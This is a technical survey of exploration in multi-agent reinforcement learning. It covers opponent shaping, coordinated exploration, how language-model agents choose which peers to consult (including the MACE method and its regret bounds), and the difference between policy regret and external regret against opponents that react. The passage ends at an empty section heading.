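One way to decide whether a trial is worthwhile is to estimate how much it would improve later decisions. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) did this for a single learner, using the classical idea of the value of information. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) had already presented agents that model their rivals and explore their behaviour. Exploration significantly improved the agents' results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A follow-up, *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998), gave the agent a probability distribution over several models of its opponent. The agent looks ahead and scores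 each action by its long-run contribution to both reward and knowledge of the opponent.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier extended look-ahead to agents who also don't know the rewards or how the state changes. Their agent sees the current state and everyone's actions. Its belief b consists of probabilities for the possible games, probabilities for the others' strategies, the current state and a record of the relevant history. The value of taking action a with belief b is

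Q(a, b) = the expected value of r + γ·V(b′),

where r is the immediate reward, b′ is the updated belief and V(b′) is the value of the best action under that belief. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expectation covers everything the others might do and everything that might happen as a result. The formula needs no exploration bonus, because information already raises V(b′) when it leads to better choices.

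A lasting change in another agent's behaviour affects the learner's value through the history. If the other agent's strategy depends on how the learner has treated it, an action that provokes that agent lowers the continuation value V(b′).

Suppose the manufacturer buys one part a day for 10 and the part is worth 15 to it, so it earns 5 a day. It considers offering 8. An accommodating supplier would accept and keep the price at 8, which raises the earnings to 7. A proud supplier would refuse, deliver nothing that day and charge 11 from then on, which lowers them to 4. The manufacturer thinks that the supplier is accommodating with probability 0.3. With N days left and no discounting, its expected earnings are

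- 5N if it leaves the price alone
- 0.3 × 7N + 0.7 × 4(N − 1) = 4.9N − 2.8 if it offers 8.

The offer is a mistake for every N. If the manufacturer overlooked the lasting change and assumed that a proud supplier would go back to charging 10, it would calculate 0.3 × 7N + 0.7 × 5(N − 1) = 5.6N − 3.5. Over 100 days, it would expect the offer to gain 56.5, but it would lose 12.8 on average.

In a bandit problem, a long enough future justifies trying any option that has some fixed chance of being better, because a bad trial does harm only once and a discovery helps in every later round. In this game, the harm from a bad trial lasts as long as the benefit from a good one would, so the offer can be worth making only if the probability of an accommodating supplier is above one third, however many days remain. The assumption that mistakes can be undone therefore matters even in a game this small.

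Look-ahead quickly requires too much computation. Two agents with three actions each have nine joint actions. If each joint action can lead to ten rewards, the agent has to consider 90 possible updated beliefs one step ahead and about 5.9 billion five steps ahead. For each of these, it has to average over the possible games and strategies. Cutting the look-ahead short saves computation but can miss the most important harm, because another agent's reaction may take many rounds to show. Albrecht and Stone conclude that the exponential growth in computation makes such methods intractable in complex settings.

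Chalkiadakis and Boutilier therefore tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead, and the other samples five possible games and estimates how much it would help to know each action's true value. Pairs of identical agents played a game with three options. Each agent receives 10 on average if both choose the first option or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. They receive a penalty if one chooses the first and the other the third, and 0 otherwise.

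With a penalty of 20 and γ = 0.95, three older methods that steer agents towards the best outcome reached one of the pairs worth 10 in almost all of 30 runs. The sampling method did so in 25 runs and the one-step method in only 14. Yet both approximations earned significantly more discounted reward, because the older methods incurred so many penalties. When the penalty was 100, versions of the two approximations that started with good information about the rewards settled on the safe pair worth 2 in 22 and 23 of the runs, and still earned much more than the older methods. Finding the best joint action is thus a poor test of exploration if the score ignores the reward lost during the search. Look-ahead was not always better, since a general-purpose learning algorithm beat the sampling method when γ was 0.75 and the penalty was 20.

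These experiments leave an important part of the theory untested. The look-ahead agents predicted each other's actions from past frequencies, as if each drew its actions from a fixed distribution. Under that model, nothing an agent does can change the other's later behaviour, so the agents never had to estimate the value of a lasting change in that behaviour.

### Joint actions and the problem of timing

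The same game shows why joint actions are hard to discover. If the penalty is 20 and an agent's partner is still choosing at random, the agent receives (10 + 0 − 20)/3 = −3.3 on average from the first option and 0.67 from the second. More data on such a partner gives the agent more evidence against the first option, although that option is part of a joint action worth 10.

With more agents, the useful trials become extremely rare. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes ε-greedy as the most basic exploration method. An ε-greedy agent chooses at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its preferred action. Suppose five agents have four actions each and ε is 0.1. Each agent takes any particular non-preferred action with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. If a good outcome requires all five to switch to one particular combination of non-preferred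 actions, they try it with probability 0.025⁵, or about once in 100 million rounds. If only one agent has to switch while the other four keep to their preferred actions, the probability is 0.025 × 0.925⁴, or about once in 55 rounds.

Most of the difficulty comes from timing, because there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions. If the five agents explored in the same rounds, still one in ten, and each then chose at random, they would try the combination with probability 0.1/1,024, or about once in 10,000 rounds. Each agent would explore as often as before, but the group would find the combination 10,000 times sooner. The agents need a shared signal to coordinate when they explore. Hao and colleagues name inconsistent exploration by individual agents as one of the main difficulties in this area, alongside the growing number of joint actions.

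The number of joint actions is easier to manage if the problem has structure. *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* presents algorithms in which agents communicate to find the best joint action under an assumed structure, without checking every combination. For example, if the value of a joint action is a sum of four terms that each depend on two neighbouring agents, five agents with four actions each must learn 4 × 16 = 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

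Another approach directs exploration to situations where coordination seems to matter. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, EMAX, formulated for POSGs. In its motivating example, two agents must lift a heavy object together. While they are apart, one agent's actions have little effect on the other's results. When they are next to the object, an agent's "lift" action succeeds only if its partner lifts too, so the results of lifting vary with the partner's choices.

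An EMAX agent detects this variation by training several separate estimates of each action's value. The estimates start from different random values and learn from different samples of the agent's experience. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

average estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates,

where β sets how much weight disagreement gets. For instance, five estimates for "lift" might be 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, while all five agree that a safe action is worth 0.3. A greedy agent takes the safe action, because the average for "lift" is only 0.2. The standard deviation for "lift" is about 0.19, so with β = 1 its score is 0.39, and the EMAX agent tries to lift. If both agents do this, they are more likely to lift in the same round. Once they lift together reliably, the results stop varying and the bonus shrinks.

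Schäfer and colleagues added EMAX to IDQN, in which each agent learns separately, and raised final returns by 185 percent in 11 tasks where each agent had its own reward. In 21 tasks with a shared reward, EMAX improved learning speed and final returns by 60 percent over IDQN, 47 percent over VDN and 538 percent over QMIX. VDN and QMIX combine the agents' individual estimates into a value for the team.

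These large gains come from test episodes, in which the agents stop exploring and follow a majority vote of their estimates. They show that EMAX finds better joint behaviour, but they do not measure how much reward the agents lost while searching for it. Disagreement is also only a rough indicator of where coordination matters, since too little data or chance can produce it too.

### Exploring how another agent learns

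The proud supplier followed a fixed rule when reacting to a low offer. An agent that runs a learning algorithm reacts by changing its policy, and another learner can try to influence that change. *LOQA* (2024) describes this, called opponent shaping, as steering the other agent throughout its learning process.

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected return. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead adjusts θ₁ to increase

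V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the second agent's next learning step. Because that step depends on θ₁, the LOLA learner takes into account how its own policy will change what the other agent learns. Earlier methods predicted the other agent's step and prepared a best response to it, without trying to influence it.

In a small game, one agent does a favour with probability y, and the learner returns it with probability x. Each favour reduces the giver's return by 1 and increases the recipient's by 3, so the learner's expected return is y(3 − x) and the other agent's is y(3x − 1). If x and y are both 0.5 and y stays fixed, raising x to 0.6 reduces the learner's return from 1.25 to 1.2. But if the other agent also learns, and its next step adds 0.1 × (3x − 1) to y, then y rises to 0.55 when x is 0.5 and to 0.58 when x is 0.6. After that step, the learner's return is 0.55 × 2.5 = 1.375 if x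 is 0.5 and 0.58 × 2.4 = 1.392 if x is 0.6. An ordinary learner, which treats y as fixed, therefore lowers x, while a LOLA learner, which accounts for the other agent's next step, raises it.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, where each agent copies the other's previous move. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) takes this as evidence that self-interested agents with a suitable learning rule can reach outcomes that are good for both.

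LOLA uses the other agent's response but hardly explores it. It assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which takes simple steps towards higher reward and does no shaping itself. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong for any other kind of opponent, including a second LOLA agent. It calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting to the opponent's shaping. Its proposed method, also called COLA, tries to remove this inconsistency.

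Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), another later method, comes closer to real exploration. It treats a whole episode as one move in a larger game and learns by trial and error which moves steer the opponent's learning in a profitable direction, so it needs no formula for the opponent's learning step. In training, however, it faces opponents that repeatedly restart their learning from scratch. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but impossible with a supplier who remembers past dealings.

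Researchers have begun to train language models to adapt to the agents they meet. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained a small language model on sequences of three games against the same opponent. The model has to infer which of several strategies the opponent uses. After each game it writes a note on its mistakes and a new plan, and it can read these notes during the next game. Its reward for a game is its score minus its score in the previous game. If the scores are R₁, R₂ and R₃, the rewards add up to

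R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃.

Only the last game counts, so the model can lose the first two without penalty if this helps it win the third. Regret, by contrast, would include the losses in all three.

In tic-tac-toe against a search-based opponent, the trained model succeeded 67.2 percent of the time. LAMER, an earlier method for training language models to explore, reached 60.2 percent, and GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method without this training across games, reached 41.4 percent. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the model tied with GiGPO at 65.6 percent, which Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum.

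The main measure is the chance of at least one success within a given number of games, which rises with the number of games even if a player learns nothing. A player with a constant 31 percent chance of winning each game has a 67 percent chance of at least one win in three games. The comparison between methods is therefore better evidence of adaptation than a rise in this measure as more games are played.

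Each opponent in the training pool also follows a fixed strategy. The model therefore learns to find out what an opponent does, which belongs in the second row of the table of trials, but it gets no practice in finding out how an opponent would change if treated differently. Choi and colleagues ran experiments on whether language models explore their peers without such training.

### Exploration that others can see

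Other agents may learn from a trial they observe without sharing the reward lost on it, which can give each agent a reason to wait for another to explore. An observer can also interfere with what the explorer learns.

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two players who learn by making small random changes to their actions and seeing how their costs respond. This works if each player's random changes are unrelated to what the other does. Suppose a shop varies its price at random to see how its profit responds. A small increase lowers its profit by 2 if its rival keeps its price the same, and the same increase by the rival raises the shop's profit by 3. If the rival learns of the shop's random changes in time to copy them, the shop's profit rises by 1 whenever it raises its price. The shop concludes that raising its price increases its profit, and more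 trials only make it more confident.

Tang and colleagues prove that, in a class of games with a single equilibrium, this kind of copying can make play settle away from that equilibrium. This can happen even when the observer's signal is noisy and arrives only some of the time, and making the random changes smaller does not remove the bias. Under some conditions, the new outcome is better for the observer. The explorer can protect itself by breaking the link between what the observer sees and what the explorer does, for example by drawing a new random change after the old one has leaked.

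This protection conflicts with coordinated exploration. Five teammates who want to explore in the same rounds need a shared signal, and a rival who intercepts it learns when they will explore.

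## Do language-model agents explore one another?

Language models often explore poorly when choosing among peers with only a prompt and a record of past results. The evidence is stronger for older and smaller models than for recent ones. Early tests used ordinary bandit problems. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) found that, with most prompts, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 often failed to settle on the best option. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues replaced the slot machines of the bandit problem with peers.

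### Choosing between two peers

In Choi and colleagues' simplest test, a language model passes each of 50 easy arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers. Peer A answers correctly with a fixed probability of 0.6, and Peer B with a fixed probability of 0.5. Before each choice, the model receives a record of how often it has asked each peer and how often each was right, along with a note that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

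In many runs, each of the three models chose the same peer almost every time, and it was often the worse one. UCB1, with a smaller exploration bonus than the standard one, rarely chose one peer almost exclusively and tended to favour the better peer. The models' choices were just as polarised when Choi and colleagues varied peer A's success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept peer B's at 0.5.

With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, settling on the wrong peer is only weak evidence of poor exploration. Even if a learner asked each peer 25 questions, the worse peer would give more correct answers about one time in five. Choosing the worse peer in all 50 rounds loses only five correct answers on average, and none when both rates are 0.5. The clearest failure came when A's rate was 0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B still often gave A nearly all the questions, which loses up to 20 correct answers. GPT-5 spread its choices more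 than the other two models but still often stuck to one peer.

A follow-up tested whether Qwen2.5-7B lacks a strategy or can't carry one out. The peers' success rates were 0.6 and 0.4. A run counted as wrong lock-in if the model chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who chooses, and with what help | Wrong lock-in | Reported regret |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with the ordinary prompt | 50.0% | 20.0 |
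| The model, with the UCB formula in the prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| The model, with UCB scores from a calculator | 0.0% | 9.9 |
| UCB1 alone | 0.0% | 9.8 |

The regret figures are too large for 50-round runs scored in the usual way, because with a gap of 0.2, choosing the worse peer in every round gives a regret of only 10. Choi and colleagues don't state the number of rounds for this test. Runs of 200 rounds would fit, because choosing the worse peer half the time would give 100 × 0.2 = 20. The figures might instead count wrong choices over 50 rounds. Neither explanation affects the lock-in rates, and the regret figures can still be used to rank the four selectors if all four were scored the same way.

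With the calculator, the model only had to pick the peer with the higher score. The result shows that a small model can follow an exploration rule when a program does the arithmetic, but not that it can explore by itself. *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result for ordinary bandits, where support from classical algorithms let smaller models outperform larger ones.

### From two peers to a game

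Choi and colleagues then studied groups of agents that consult one another and revise their answers over several rounds. They model this process as a POSG. The latent state contains every agent's unknown capabilities and all the information relevant to the task. An agent acts by choosing a peer to consult. It then observes that peer's full answer, and its reward depends on how good its own revised answer is.

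Let μₜ(a) be an agent's expected reward from consulting peer a in round t, and let aₜ be the peer it consults. Choi and colleagues define its regret after T rounds as the sum, over all rounds, of

maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ).

The comparator consults whichever peer is best in each round, so it can switch peers as often as it likes.

Since POSGs are intractable to solve exactly, Choi and colleagues propose a simpler method called MACE (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration). It treats each agent's choices as a separate contextual bandit problem, in which the learner sees some facts about every option before choosing. MACE describes each peer by nine numbers:

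- three measures of how much the peer's latest answer differs from the agent's own, based on shared words, word pairs and word triples
- three similar measures of how much the peer's answer differs from everyone else's
- the average reward from consulting that peer so far
- how far the discussion has progressed
- the constant 1, which lets the prediction have a baseline

In each round, an agent chooses a peer as follows:

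1. Put the nine numbers for each peer into a vector x.
2. Predict the reward from consulting that peer as a weighted sum of the nine numbers, with weights fitted to past rewards.
3. Add a bonus of α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where α sets the strength of exploration. The matrix A records the features that the peer had when the agent consulted it before.
4. Consult the peer with the highest total, revise the answer and update the weights and A.

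If the constant 1 were the only feature, the bonus after n consultations would be α/√(n + 1), which shrinks with experience much as UCB1's does. With all nine features, a familiar peer can regain a large bonus if its current answer differs from those the agent saw before. This selection rule, LinUCB, is older than MACE. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) uses it to choose which model should work next on a changing query.

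The reward is the average of the new answer's score and its improvement over the old answer's score. For an answer that is simply right or wrong, correcting a mistake earns 1, staying right earns 0.5, staying wrong earns 0 and abandoning a right answer earns −0.5. A program computes these rewards after every round by checking the agents' answers against the true answer, and few groups of agents would have this feedback outside an experiment. MACE also gets some information about peers that the agent hasn't consulted, because the features summarize everyone's answers.

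### What happened in groups

Choi and colleagues ran one set of experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. For each question, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B received one passage each, and the two relevant passages went to randomly chosen agents. The agents then consulted one another for five rounds.

Another set used difficult math problems from Math500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA. GPT-5 worked with three much weaker models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) for three rounds per question.

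MACE learned during the first half of each question set (300 questions for HotpotQA, 131 for Math500 and 99 for GPQA). Choi and colleagues then froze its weights for the second half. They compared it with agents that chose peers at random, agents that always consulted the same neighbour, and prompted agents. The prompted agents received the same features as MACE and an instruction to balance exploration and exploitation, then chose peers themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged across the agents, as first half / second half.

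| Method | HotpotQA | Math500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31.3 / 26.9 | 64.5 / 68.3 | 54.0 / 57.6 |
| Prompted | 22.6 / 24.3 | 61.8 / 60.3 | 43.4 / 46.0 |
| Random | 27.3 / 23.8 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 47.5 / 43.9 |
| Same neighbour | 27.0 / 24.7 | 59.9 / 54.2 | 46.0 / 45.2 |

MACE did best in all six comparisons. Prompted agents did worse than random choice in the first half of both HotpotQA and GPQA, but better in the other four cases. The smaller differences are hard to judge because the published error bars show variation among the agents, not among repeated runs.

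In the HotpotQA test, the ten agents are identical and their passages change with each question, so no peer is better than another in the long run. The test therefore has little to do with identifying capable peers. Repeatedly consulting one peer does harm because the agent misses what the other passages contain. MACE can still learn what sort of answer to seek, such as one that differs from the agent's own.

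The exploration bonus mattered most. Without it, MACE's first-half score fell from 31.3 to 21.0, well below random choice. UCB1, which ignores the features, reached 29.3. The bonus may help partly by making agents rotate among their peers, since it tends to shrink for a peer that an agent has just consulted. Too large a bonus also does harm, and α worked best between 0.5 and 1. Putting the numerical features into words for the prompted agents made almost no difference.

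The weights that MACE learned on HotpotQA also worked on 2WikiMultihopQA, a harder set of similar questions. Without further training, MACE answered 18.2 percent correctly, compared with 16.2 percent for random choice and 12.3 percent for prompted agents.

On GPQA, the prompted GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Choi and colleagues interpret this as overcommitment to an arbitrary early favourite. But Qwen2.5-7B was the most accurate of the three weaker models before the discussion, at about 35 percent. Mistral 7B had overtaken it after one round, probably by consulting GPT-5. If so, Mistral 7B had become more accurate but had little to offer GPT-5 beyond GPT-5's own answers. A peer's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness once the peers learn from one another.

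Choi and colleagues also say that GPT-5 benefits from MACE, but their figures barely support this. In the first half of GPQA, GPT-5 finished at 66.7 percent with MACE and 70.7 percent with random choice. The weaker models gained much more. On the second half of Math500, Mistral 7B rose from 6 percent to 63 percent with MACE and to 41 percent with random choice.

MACE's advantage shrinks when the peers are more alike. In a group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, MACE and the prompted agents collected similar rewards over time on GPQA. MACE's final accuracy was still higher than theirs, at 74.8 percent against 72.7 in the first half and 76.5 against 72.2 in the second. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on Math500, MACE finished the second half at 50.5 percent, compared with 49.6 for always consulting the same neighbour. Late in that half, its total reward fell below that of random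 choice.

### Two theorems

Choi and colleagues prove that MACE has sublinear expected regret under these assumptions:

- The expected reward from consulting a peer is exactly a weighted sum of its features, with weights that never change. This is the realizability condition.
- The features and weights have bounded size.
- The random part of the reward rarely takes extreme values (it is sub-Gaussian).
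- The exploration strength α has a particular value, α_T, which grows like √(ln T).

With N peers and d features, the expected regret is then at most

2α_T·√(2TNd·ln(1 + T/(dλ))) + 3/2,

where λ, which is at least 1, sets how strongly the fitting procedure pulls the weights towards zero. The bound grows like √T·ln T.

The proof relies on optimism, as UCB1's does. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, every prediction differs from the true value by at most its bonus. When this holds, the loss in each round is at most twice the chosen peer's bonus. The bonuses shrink fast enough that their sum grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

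This guarantee is too loose to be informative at the scale of the experiments. The HotpotQA experiment had ten peers, nine features and 1,500 rounds in each half. Because rewards lie between −0.5 and 1, total regret in each half cannot exceed 2,250, but the bound exceeds 14,000 if all that is known about the noise is that it keeps rewards in that range. On the same assumption, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only after more than 200,000 rounds. The theorem also requires α to be at least 6 for 1,500 rounds, far above the values that worked best.

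The second theorem applies the greedy trap to peers. One peer succeeds with probability 3/4 and all the others with probability 1/4. With probability at least 1/16, the best peer fails its first trial while another succeeds. The greedy agent then permanently loses 1/2 per round, so expected regret is at least (T − 1)/32.

Choi and colleagues restate this as at least δ(T − 1)/8, where δ is the peers' diversity, measured as their average distance from the group's mean ability. They conclude that exploration becomes more valuable as diversity grows. In their own example, however, going from two peers to ten lowers δ from 0.25 to 0.09, yet the loss from this trap rises from about 0.03 to 0.12 per round, because more weak peers get a chance to succeed by luck.

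### How the guarantee differs from the game

The greedy counterexample is stationary, meaning the peers' success rates never change. The theorem for MACE lets a peer's features change when it revises its answer. But the comparator takes the features in each round as given, including any changes that the agent's earlier choices caused.

Suppose an agent can consult an expert who is right 60 percent of the time or a novice who is right 40 percent of the time but improves to 90 percent after ten consultations. An agent that always consults the expert has zero regret by this definition, because the novice stays at 40 percent and the expert is the better choice in every round. Over 100 rounds, it gets 60 correct answers on average. An agent that always consults the novice has a regret of 10 × 0.2 = 2 but averages 4 + 81 = 85 correct answers. Policy regret would include the 25 additional correct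 answers that the first agent could have gotten by consulting the novice.

To compare methods, Choi and colleagues plot a different quantity, the total reward of a group that chooses peers at random minus that of a group that uses the method being tested. Each group makes its own choices and produces its own sequence of answers, so the comparison includes the effects of earlier choices. It shows whether MACE does better than random choice, but not how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

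Choi and colleagues defend the simplification mainly on practical grounds. Agents can't solve the full game, but MACE needs only a small calculation for each peer, and its features can reflect changes in the peers' answers. The measured gains on held-out questions and on 2WikiMultihopQA support this case by showing that a method can help even when its theoretical assumptions don't hold exactly. However, they can't establish that the regret bound applies to agents who keep changing one another.

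A variant called MACE-TD takes some later effects into account. Instead of fitting its weights to the immediate reward alone, it fits them to

reward now + 0.9 × the highest estimated value of any choice in the next round.

An agent can then learn to consult a peer whose answer will be useful later in the same discussion. This doesn't cover effects that last from one question to the next, such as the novice's improvement.

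MACE-TD was no better than MACE overall. Its regret relative to random choice was similar to MACE's on HotpotQA and Math500 and clearly higher on GPQA, although its final GPQA accuracy was similar or slightly better. On HotpotQA, its answers were worse during the learning phase. As a group, its agents consulted a wider range of peers than the prompted agents did, which Choi and colleagues take as an early sign that cooperation might emerge.

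### Tests of newer models

Choi and colleagues call insufficient exploration a fundamental limitation of current language-model agents. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, and results for later models are more mixed.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they rely on, check or help imperfect partners over three decisions. The scenarios are small enough to solve exactly. Chu and Huang measure regret as the extra expected loss from an action compared with the best available one, assuming optimal decisions afterwards. Unlike Choi and colleagues' measure, this includes an action's effects on what the model learns and on how the partner later performs.

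In one scenario, a model plans a route with two advisers. Reserving both advisers' routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, while reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked. If later decisions are optimal, relying on one adviser has the lower total expected cost, 8.681 compared with 9.282 for reserving both.

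In 15 scenarios of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol made the better long-term choice every time. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each did so in 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 9, Qwen3.8 27B in 3, Claude Sonnet 5 in 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. GPT-5.6 Sol also made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 percent of the 324 scenarios. Some language models therefore do give up immediate reward for information about their partners.

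Claude Sonnet 5 paid for information when it was offered as an explicit test. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought a worthwhile audit every time but never gave up an immediate saving to learn from how it divided the work. In other scenarios, it bought a test in 29 of 32 cases where the test wasn't worth the cost. All the prompts gave the odds and the rules by which partners change, so a model had to plan well but didn't have to discover how its partners learn.

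Some recent models explore badly in problems with no other agents. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000, as in a laboratory search for a better protein. The models ran with little or no reasoning. On an artificial landscape, the two simple scripted strategies without inside information used 24 and 38 percent of their measurements to retest candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 used 75 percent of its measurements this way, GPT-6.1 Sol 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 percent. All five models ended with a worse candidate than either of these strategies.

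Karim and Keon traced the excessive repetition to a shortage of ideas about what to try next. A list of untried candidates reduced repetition in all three models that repeated most, while a summary of past measurements changed it by at most five percentage points. A model may therefore keep choosing the same option because it cannot come up with a promising alternative, rather than because it is overconfident in its favourite. This explanation does not apply to the two-peer test, because the prompt names both options.

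The names of the options can affect a model's choices as much as the results do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options. When the labels were random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had about the same regret as UCB1, roughly 15 percent of the maximum. When the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B's regret rose to between 71 and 90 percent of the maximum, depending on the scenario, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's to between 17 and 27 percent. A peer's name or reputation might mislead a model in the same way, though the study didn't test this.

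*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on searching partly hidden maps for a goal and for the places they had to visit first. It counted moves as errors if no sensible strategy would include them, such as circling through explored areas without progress. Models with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often, partly because a model can't reach a goal it hasn't found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time.

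Support greatly helped the weaker models. One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration raised its success rate from 63 to 80 percent, and an organized record of what it had seen raised it to 93 percent. Prompting can therefore improve exploration in some tasks, though it did little for the agents Choi and colleagues tested.

Other work suggests dividing the job between a language model and an algorithm. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple search strategies consistently beat language models on interactive tasks, where the models often committed early to a mediocre solution. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) found that more capable models tended to explore better. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models used past data less well than simple linear regression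 but were good at suggesting what to try when there were many options with meaningful descriptions. An agent could therefore use a language model to think of questions for its peers and a rule such as LinUCB to choose which peer to ask.

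## What does ordinary regret miss when the other players react?

External regret holds the other players' actions fixed. If those players react to the learner, the learner can achieve low regret by provoking them to treat it badly. This can happen even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two actions.

### Two verdicts on tit-for-tat

In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, so it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous action.

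Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects gets 5 in one round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. A learner that always cooperates gets 300.

Their order reverses under external regret. The defector faced one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating against those same moves would have earned 3, so the defector's external regret is zero. The cooperator faced 100 cooperations, against which always defecting would have earned 500, so its external regret is 200, or 2 per round.

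Nobody could earn that 500, because tit-for-tat stops cooperating as soon as the learner defects. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret either by earning more or, without earning any more, by reducing what the comparator would have earned.

Policy regret lets the opponent respond to the comparator. If rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ, it is the largest value, over all actions a, of

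r₁(a) + r₂(a, a) + … + r_T(a, …, a)

minus the learner's expected total reward. The comparator now plays a from the first round, and each reward depends on that alternative past. If the opponent fixes all its moves in advance, policy regret equals external regret. Against tit-for-tat they disagree completely.

| Learner's strategy over 100 rounds | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
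|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

### Opponents that never forget

Policy regret is a sensible measure here, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the learner's first action. Suppose the learner plays action y first with probability p. The opponent sets every later reward to 0 if the first action was y and to 1 otherwise. The learner then loses p(T − 1) on average compared with always playing another action. With two actions, the opponent can choose y to be the more likely first action, so the learner loses at least half of the available reward on average. Its external regret is zero because its actions after the first round don't affect its rewards.

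An opponent can also defeat a particular algorithm by simulating it. EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, chooses options at random and favours those with better past results. If the opponent sets each option's loss equal to the probability that the simulated EXP3 currently gives it, an EXP3 player's probabilities move towards equality and it keeps losing at a steady rate. A player that stuck to one option would lose less and less, because the simulated EXP3 would give that option a lower and lower probability.

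Both opponents use the whole history, as does a player following grim trigger, who never cooperates again after a single defection. Sublinear policy regret becomes possible if the opponent has a memory bound m, meaning that the reward in each round depends only on the learner's current action and its previous m actions (m = 1 for tit-for-tat).

### Playing in blocks

Arora and colleagues address this by repeating each action long enough for the opponent's reaction to show. They take an ordinary bandit algorithm, play each action it selects for a block of τ rounds, and give the algorithm the block's average reward as if the block had been one round.

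Against tit-for-tat, blocks of three rounds are long enough to reverse the comparison between the two actions.

| Action in the previous block | Cooperate for three rounds | Defect for three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
| Defect | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

In a single round, defecting earns more than cooperating, whether the learner previously cooperated (5 against 3) or defected (1 against 0). Over three rounds, cooperating earns more in both cases. The bandit algorithm can therefore learn to cooperate without a model of the opponent.

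If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, and blocks are longer than m, the policy regret of the block version is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

The first term arises because the learner makes only about T/τ decisions, but each mistake lasts τ rounds. The middle term covers the start of each block, where the opponent is still reacting to the previous one. The last τ allows for an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks shrink the middle term but leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. When R(J) grows like √J, the best block length grows like T^(1/3), and policy regret grows like T^(2/3).

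With EXP3, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and an opponent that remembers one round, the formula gives blocks of about 47 rounds for a million-round game. Policy regret is then at most about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. The learner does not need to know m, the number of rounds the opponent remembers, though the bound grows in proportion to m + 1.

In 2012, Arora and colleagues could not say whether a better method would achieve a lower rate. In 2014, Dekel and colleagues proved that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandit learners, even if the opponent remembers only one round and reacts only by penalizing switches between actions. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while the √T typical of bandits whose opponents don't react is 1,000.

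### Giving each strategy time to work

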